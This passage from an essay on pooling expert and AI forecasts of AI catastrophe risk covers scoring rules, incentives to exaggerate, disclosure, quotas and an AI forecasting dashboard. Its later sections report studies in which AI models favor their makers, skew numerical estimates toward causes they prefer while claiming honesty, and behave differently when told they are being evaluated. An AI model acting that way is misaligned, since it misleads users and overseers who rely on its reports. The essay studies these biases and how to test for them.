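The accuracy score is the probability that an expert whose distributions were right would do at least this badly by chance. If the ten answers fall in the six intervals 0, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0 times, the score is 0.82. If the expert is overconfident and the counts are 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, the score is 0.01. The method multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions, and weights the experts in proportion to the product. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, so the weights depend mostly on accuracy.

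An expert can raise their information score by moving the five points closer together. Halving the distance between the outer points roughly doubles the score. This trick usually fails on the test questions. If the first expert halved their ranges and their honest uncertainty followed a bell curve, about four of the ten answers would typically fall outside the outer points. Their accuracy score would then be about 0.19, and doubling the information score would not make up for the loss.

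The test can't stop an expert from answering its questions honestly and then lying about the risk of catastrophe. It makes such a lie more effective, because an expert who has earned 30% of the weight can raise the pooled forecast from 2% to about 31% by reporting 100%. AI company staff may also do well on questions about next year's models because they have seen the models, which doesn't show that they have good judgment about catastrophes.

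Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) note in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* that measuring a forecaster's track record takes many more test questions for probabilities of yes/no events than for quantities, so organizers often leave the test out. Test questions may therefore work better for forecasts of arrival dates than for forecasts of whether a catastrophe will happen.

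Hanea and colleagues weighted people by signs of good judgment, such as the quality of their reasoning, willingness to change their minds and knowledge of the subject, and tested the results on three sets of predictions. Most of these methods did better than the plain average and the median, though the differences between methods were mostly small. Their forecasters had no obvious stake in the pooled figure. If panelists knew that long explanations or a change of mind earned extra weight, someone with a stake could easily supply both.

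On AI risk, such weights might change little, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament was not correlated with people's estimates of existential risk.

### Correcting for a declared interest

If organizers know that a group inflates its forecasts, they can try to reverse the inflation. Suppose that a tie to a company multiplies the odds that people report by 1.5, as ties to a drug's maker did for committee votes. The organizers could divide the odds of everyone with such a tie by 1.5. A dishonest 7.3% would become the 5% that the forecaster believes. But a colleague's honest 5% would become 3.4%. A colleague who expected the correction would have to report 7.3% to count as 5%, so the correction would penalize honest forecasters and encourage them to exaggerate.

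The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this problem in a 1982 model of cheap talk, in which an expert can say anything without penalty. The expert knows a fact that a decision maker doesn't, and wants the decision maker to choose a figure higher than the truth by a fixed amount. Both know the size of this bias. For example, suppose the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 10%, and the expert wants the published figure to be one percentage point too high.

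Exact reports are worthless here, because an expert who expected to be believed would always add a point. But the expert can still credibly say whether the risk is above or below 3%. The decision maker then publishes the middle of the range the expert names, which is 1.5% for 0–3% and 6.5% for 3–10%. An expert who knows that the risk is exactly 3% wants a published figure of 4%, which is equally far from both. An expert who knows that the risk is lower therefore prefers 1.5%, and one who knows that it is higher prefers 6.5%, so nobody gains by naming the wrong range. If the bias is half a point instead of one, the expert can credibly distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about 1.3% and 4.7%. If it is 2.5 points or more, the expert can't credibly convey anything.

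A decision maker who knows the bias can remove it on average but can't recover the lost precision. Without knowing its direction, they can't even remove it on average. Two shareholders may have opposite biases, so a correction that is right for one would double the other's error. Guesses about direction can also be wrong, as a skeptic's would have been in the surveys of nuclear power costs.

### Disclosure, quotas and the full spread of reports

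Organizers could ask panelists to disclose shares, salaries and grants, which would help readers judge the result, but disclosure can also backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough.

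A more useful form of disclosure is to also publish the median with each interest group left out in turn. If removing everyone who holds AI shares barely changes the figure, readers don't need to know whether those people were honest. The researchers who checked the drug committees for conflicts of interest did something similar. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but the groups must be large enough to hide individual answers.

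Quotas by affiliation limit a bloc's size before anyone reports. If a bloc makes up 10% of the panel, it can move the median no further than about the 56th percentile of the other reports. At 20% the limit is about the 63rd percentile, and at 40% it is about the 83rd. However, affiliation is a poor guide to stakes, because a professor may own shares and a former employee may still hold options. A strict quota on company staff also excludes people who have seen the newest systems and may be the only ones with relevant evidence.

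An organizer might instead recruit equal numbers from opposing camps and let their exaggerations cancel out. This works for the median but not for the average. Suppose 20 members of a panel of 100 report 100%, 20 report 0% and the other 60 honestly report 2%. The median is 2%, but the average is 21.2%, because a forecast can be much further above 2% than below it.

Publishing every report lets readers see whether a median of 5% comes from general agreement or from two opposed groups, and it preserves the extreme minority forecasts that a median discards. But readers can then calculate the average themselves, which restores the incentive to exaggerate. Grouping the answers into bands would reduce that incentive. If the top band were "over 50%", nobody could gain attention by reporting 99% instead of 51%. Publishing percentiles also gives forecasters no reason to misreport if they want every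 published figure to be as close as possible to their own belief. Each percentile is the report at a fixed rank, and by Moulin's theorem such a rule is strategyproof.

### Replacing people with AI models

An organizer might hope to avoid stakes by asking AI models, which own no shares and have no careers to protect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard of AI models' forecasts, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), on 11 September 2026. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with at most one per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the institute's project page, the dashboard runs weekly, and each model does its own web research and gives a short rationale with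 its forecast.

The published figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts:

| AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity | AIRO | LEAP's median expert |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two. Neither of those can be above 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%.

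If GPT-6 Astra had answered zero, the dashboard would have shown between 3% and 3.75%, and if Opus 5 had answered 100%, it would have shown at most 7.5%. A company with two of the four models has much more power than a company with one. If both OpenAI models had answered zero, the figure would have been 0.75%, and if both had answered 100%, it would have been over 50%. Allowing only one model per company and using an odd number of companies would remove this weakness.

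Both companies have a stake in the result, though it could bias the forecasts in either direction. There is no evidence that either has tried to influence them. The models' median forecast is three times the experts', so if the companies wanted reassuring figures, they didn't get them. Opus 5 gave 1.5% and Fable 5.1 at least 4.5%, so bias in favor of their common maker can't explain both forecasts.

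Researchers have found that some models favor their makers on other subjects. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favorably than others'. They found no evidence of this bias in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 means that a model always defends its maker and always condemns the rest. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar bias in judgments of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. In 20 of 24 tests, models gave higher ratings to the option that matched the identity they believed they had.

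The closest evidence on forecasts comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a model could take the question to be about that company's prospects. But some Claude models also favored Anthropic on a question about whether anyone would achieve artificial general intelligence, where the company's name appeared only as a tag in a quoted post.

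A model's moral preferences may bias its estimates more than loyalty to its maker does. In another test, Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. An unbiased model would have done so half the time. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while writing that its answer was honest.

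A model that regards caution about AI as good for the world could likewise inflate a risk forecast, and its written rationale might not reveal this. No known study has tested whether models do this, or whether they skew forecasts of catastrophe to suit their developers.

Combining several AI models may improve a forecast only slightly, even if the models are unbiased. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, four equally good models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and no number of models would be worth more than 1.3. At 0.2, a large panel of people is worth about five. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because everybody errs in the same direction when an unlikely event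 happens, which raises the correlation between any two forecasters. The models were also from the GPT-4o generation and did no web research.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, also made very similar forecasts on 113 questions. They then looked for the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but removing it worsened the combined forecast most, because its forecasts differed more from the other models'. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference.

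AIRO's selection rule tends to reduce diversity among its models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more similar between models from the same company and between more accurate models. AIRO chooses the four top scorers and allows two per company, which makes shared errors more likely on both counts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the others. A dashboard that included a less capable model from a third company might therefore be more accurate as well as harder to influence.

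Ability is less of an obstacle. The institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026. Earlier that year, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the benchmark compares models with human forecasts collected only once, in 2024, and that many of its questions cover weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake too. Neither ForecastBench nor any test of human forecasters can check forecasts for 2050.

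Using models doesn't remove human stakes either. Models learn from what people write, and AIRO's models also search the web before they answer, so they can find estimates published by company heads, campaigners and earlier panels. A campaigner who can't join the panel can still try to influence the forecast by publishing articles for the models to read. Spiro found that the models' errors resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five subjects), and concluded that the models had inherited human biases.

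Organizers can test models for strategic reporting more easily than they can test people. An organizer could ask the same model the same question hundreds of times, saying in half the runs that the answer will appear on a public dashboard and in the other half that nobody will publish it. A consistent difference would show that the prospect of publication changes the forecast. The wording would need care, because in the giraffe test Claude Opus 4.7's bias almost disappeared when Betley and colleagues told it that the question was part of an evaluation.
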